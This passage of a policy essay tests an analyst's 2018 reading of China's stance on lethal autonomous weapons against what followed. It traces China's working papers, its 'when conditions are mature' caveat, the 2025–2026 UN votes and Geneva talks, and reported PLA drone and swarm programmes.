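The PLA is not alone in wanting to keep control of its weapons. Evans describes a November 2017 intervention in which the United States assumed that states would not develop and field weapons they could not control. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) explains that Pentagon policy requires measures to ensure that an autonomous weapon stops or seeks further input from an operator if it cannot finish its attack in the intended time. A weapon with no means of termination would also fail to meet this requirement. Kania's argument about command culture may explain why China felt strongly about control, but the United States did not want such weapons either.

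Like China, the United States protected its freedom to develop autonomous weapons, and it did so openly in the working paper it submitted on 3 April. It argued that autonomous functions could spare civilians, for instance by letting munitions destroy themselves when they miss, or by making weapons accurate enough to carry smaller warheads. It concluded that states should encourage such innovation "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" it. This humanitarian argument for developing the weapons also served the interests of the United States, which had the most advanced military technology.

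Russia was blunter. The Russian Federation's *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition* (2018) praised the CCW as a forum that balances humanitarian concerns against the "legitimate defense interests of States". Later that year, Russia insisted on cutting the Group's meeting time for 2019 from ten days to seven, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. China (2022) later used similar language, asking countries to balance "legitimate defense development" with humanitarian concerns. That counts against deception as an explanation, because a government trying to hide its military interest in the technology would be unlikely to mention it in a UN paper.

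Britain offers the closest parallel to China's use of a definition. The Ministry of Defence described an autonomous system as one able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no machine could then do, and said that Britain had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. Evans observes that such a narrow definition made this promise easier to give. Two British campaign groups worried that the definition would in effect permit weapons with too much autonomy. Kania's objection to the Chinese definition is nearly the same. The British case can be explained without a doctrine of legal warfare, because a government that wants to reassure the public and keep its weapons programmes has an obvious reason to define the forbidden weapon as something it does not plan to build.

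Asking for a treaty still sets China apart from the United States, Russia and Britain. Kania's suggestion about rhetorical closeness to the ban's supporters explains this request better than legal warfare does. Britain and the United States had allies among the states that saw no need for new law, while many of the developing countries whose support China courts wanted a treaty. Because China defined the weapons narrowly and five states had declared their opposition to a treaty, it could side with the developing countries at very little risk to its own plans.

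## How Kania's reading compares with China's conduct since 2018

In her article, Kania expected China to keep its diplomatic position flexible, go on developing military AI, and insist on controlling its weapons. Hardly anyone in 2018 thought the PLA would stop working on AI, so how far China's weapons can now act alone matters more than whether the work continued. Her expectation about diplomacy could more easily have proved wrong, since China has had eight years to explain what it wants. China has become more precise about what a ban should cover but vaguer about when negotiations should begin.

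### The 2022 working paper

In December 2021 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented a position paper on military AI to a review conference of the CCW. The South China Morning Post reported that he urged countries, "especially great powers", to show restraint in developing AI weapons. His appeal addressed development and so went beyond the ban China supported in 2018, which covered only use, but he did not propose a rule.

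China returned to the definition in an August 2022 working paper, starting from the "killing chain", which runs from observing a target to attacking it. China argued that a weapon can be autonomous at some links of this chain without causing indiscriminate harm, and that a general ban might therefore weaken countries' legitimate defences. It saw no humanitarian concern in autonomy outside the chain and gave reconnaissance drones as an example. But China also listed observation as a link in the chain, and a reconnaissance drone may be finding targets for other weapons to hit.

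China then divided autonomous weapons into two classes. "Unacceptable" systems have all five characteristics from 2018, and states could work towards a legal instrument prohibiting them, on the model of the blinding laser protocol. "Acceptable" systems may be highly autonomous but must always be under human control. People must be able to suspend them at any time, and the systems must comply with the basic principles of humanitarian law. States would regulate these systems.

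China linked its definition to the ban by putting the two in consecutive paragraphs. This supports Kania's inference that they already belonged together in 2018, although it can't show what the delegation was thinking then.

Some of the wording is still imprecise. China wrote that the basic characteristics of unacceptable systems "should include but not limited to" the five it listed, so it might add others. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list, each addition would make the ban narrower. China also did not repeat that the ban would cover only use, but its model, the laser protocol, does not forbid development, which suggests that this limit remained. China separately asked countries for "self-restraint" in research and development.

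Some weapons also fall into neither class. A radar-hunting missile that nobody can recall is too selective to count as unacceptable, but it isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. China did not say how to treat such a weapon. If states treated the conditions for acceptable systems as binding, they would rule out far more weapons than the proposed ban would.

China attached conditions to the weapons outside its proposed ban, which partly answers Kania's worry that a narrow ban would legitimise everything it left out. But China let each country decide how to meet those conditions. A new international prohibition would cover only the nearly empty class of unacceptable weapons, and calling the rest "acceptable" is close to the legitimation Kania feared.

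### Waiting for conditions to mature

Neither Kania nor the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported any condition attached to China's call for a protocol in April 2018. Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum writing for the Lieber Institute, quotes a 2024 statement in which China supported a binding instrument only "when conditions are ripe". In October 2025 the delegation told the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that it supported negotiations "when the conditions are mature". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) says that, before negotiating, states should seek consensus on how to characterise the weapons and the scope of regulation.

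Wanting a definition before a treaty is reasonable, and China had asked for one in 2016. But China set no test for deciding when conditions were mature, and under the consensus rule it can itself block the agreement it is waiting for. In September 2025, by contrast, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the Group of Experts' draft text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

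On 6 November 2025 the First Committee adopted a resolution urging the Group to complete its work on the elements of an instrument. According to Mako, 156 states voted in favour, the United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained. Later that month, China's *Working paper* (2025) for the annual meeting of CCW members supported continued discussion aimed at "substantive progress as soon as possible". China mentioned neither a ban nor the five characteristics, but this is weak evidence of a retreat because the paper covered the whole treaty and gave more space to clearing landmines than to autonomous weapons.

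China also declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI, as did the United States. An analyst quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* says both governments thought its principles were too general and lacked practical binding force. If that was China's reason, it is hard to reconcile with China's lack of urgency about a binding treaty.

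### Agreement on a definition

One of China's conditions came much closer to being met in September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text was part of the final report that the Group of Experts adopted by consensus. The Group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting for the review conference that the report also required human control and judgement and included measures on risk and accountability. His remarks are in the machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

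China may have accepted a broader definition than its own when it joined the consensus. The chair's 2025 draft characterised the weapons, roughly, as systems that can select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. It did not require them to be indiscriminate, impossible to stop or able to learn. The final text may differ from the draft, because Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes to the report at the last minute. States agreed to the report without deciding whether the eventual instrument would be binding, which made it easier for China to accept.

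At the preparatory meeting, the Chinese delegation favoured new rules for emerging technologies and hoped for a plan for the Group's next stage that all parties could accept, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), a transcript of the opening session. The next day China asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate". Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, while Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. China's wording left room for either a treaty negotiation or more discussion.

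This is better evidence for Kania's reading than anything available to her in 2018. China had said that states should first agree on a characterisation. When they did, its delegation welcomed the result but did not say in either statement whether conditions were now mature. China's position therefore stayed flexible after one of its reasons for waiting had largely gone. This does not prove that the vagueness was deliberate, because China could still argue that the scope of regulation remained open.

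### The votes and talks of autumn 2026

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations", according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it. Løvold does not name the abstaining countries, so the account shows that China did not vote against the resolution, but not whether China supported it. A vote in favour would have been a change from 2025, while an abstention would have continued China's previous line.

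The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol due in 2028. Seven countries wanted to finish within one year. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the conference, gives an idea of how much support for a treaty had grown since 2018, when the campaign counted 26 states in favour of a ban.

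In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) follows the proposal through the final night. Its supporters first dropped the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. Løvold publishes his newsletter through Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, so he had reason to see the outcome as a defeat.

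States at the UN talks agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people might take a more pessimistic view.

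China's part in these talks is less clear. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, places China and Iran among states that supported a new protocol or were willing to have one. This group covers a wide range of positions, since the summary also includes European and NATO states in it but lists Britain, France and Germany among those that resisted being bound by new law. China may have argued for a binding protocol or only been willing to accept one. Løvold's account of the night does not mention China, which is consistent with China not obstructing the talks but does not show how strongly it supported them.

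If the Guardian's account is right, it counts against the most suspicious reading of China's position, which is that China would stop supporting a treaty once one seemed possible. It is much weaker evidence against Kania's own reading, because being willing to accept a protocol commits China to little while Russia is blocking one. As in 2018, other states' opposition meant China never had to decide whether to accept binding rules.

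In March 2026 Mako forecast that China's stance would not change markedly. He expected its delegates to keep asking for mature conditions and the talks to produce small wording changes that left the status quo intact. The outcome in November was close to his forecast, but his explanation fits events less well. He had argued that China's narrow criteria helped to keep states divided over definitions. By November states had agreed on a characterisation, with China's consent, and the remaining dispute was over whether to negotiate at all. China's definition can't explain why Russia rejected the word "negotiate".

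### Weapons since 2018

China continued to develop autonomous weapons, as Kania expected. Her 2020 Brookings Institution paper, *"AI weapons" in China's military innovation*, describes how the PLA and the defence industry invested in robotics and swarming. The weapons that Chinese sources called autonomous had mostly grown out of China's existing strengths in drones and missiles, and she found their sophistication hard to judge. Her 2021 article, *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs*, attributes the PLA's interest partly to fear of falling behind the United States.

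The 2020 paper also complicates her earlier argument that the PLA's command culture would restrain it. She warned that the PLA, in seeking an advantage, could rush to deploy weapons that were unsafe, untested or unreliable in combat. Commanders who dislike uncontrollable weapons may still field one because they overestimate their control over it.

Manufacturers' advertising is the least reliable evidence of what these weapons can do. Gregory Allen (2019), in *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, quotes the drone maker Ziyan's claim that its Blowfish A2, a small armed helicopter, carries out precision strikes autonomously. This claim does not show that the drone can choose its own targets, because a drone that flies itself to coordinates supplied by an operator could also fit the description.

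Procurement records are more informative because they show what the PLA buys. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, examined 343 contracts for AI equipment from 2020. Autonomous vehicles accounted for a large share, and the PLA also bought target-recognition software. Both are components of an autonomous weapon, but a contract for either does not show whether a person approves the attack.

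Reuters reviewed later patents, research papers and tenders for *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025). It found a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs, and a patent filing from Beihang University on using the Chinese AI model DeepSeek to help drone swarms make decisions. Reuters could not establish whether the tender was fulfilled. The patent filing is even weaker evidence, because a patent can describe something that nobody has built.

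More can be said about China's prototypes than about its weapons in service. In December 2025 Chinese state media reported the first flight of the Jiutian, a large drone intended to release smaller ones in the air. A first flight does not demonstrate a working swarm, and the ability to release drones does not show whether a human selects their targets. China acquired the Israeli Harpy, which finds its own targets, long before the Geneva talks, so the PLA's interest in such weapons predates the current programmes.

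None of these weapons appears to have all five of the characteristics China listed. As Kania expected, the known programmes therefore don't contradict what China has said in Geneva, even where they might lead to weapons that most people would call autonomous. The evidence does not show that China has fielded AI-guided swarms that choose and attack people without supervision. Activists quoted by ABC News in November 2026 said armed forces in a few conflicts had already used drones that can strike independently, though not widely. ABC did not attribute those uses to China.

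### What China has said about human control

China's language on human control has been firmer than its language on a treaty. China rejected the phrase "meaningful human control" as too vague in 2016 and wrote only of "human control" in the 2022 paper, although Mako describes it as insisting on "meaningful human control". Campaigners use "meaningful" to exclude supervision that is only nominal. Mako concludes that China's position fits systems with a human on the loop better than it fits a requirement for someone to approve every attack.

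Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". China used nearly the same words in 2022 to describe acceptable weapons, so the phrase fits its existing position and may not imply any new limit on the PLA.

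The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. According to Bot Mutiny, the American delegation in Geneva said the leaders had discussed human control over autonomous weapons, but the delegation remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. The accounts share the general idea of human control, but only Bessent's describes a commitment about military decisions. Even that commitment would allow a person to approve a mission and leave the choice of targets to the weapon.

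China's public statements have matched Kania's expectation that it would insist on control, but there is little evidence of what happens inside the PLA. Mako points out that China, like other major powers, reveals very little about its legal reviews of new weapons. The 2022 paper's most demanding promise is that people can suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. That would be hard to do with a drone that has lost its radio link, yet armies want autonomy partly so that drones can keep fighting when jammed.
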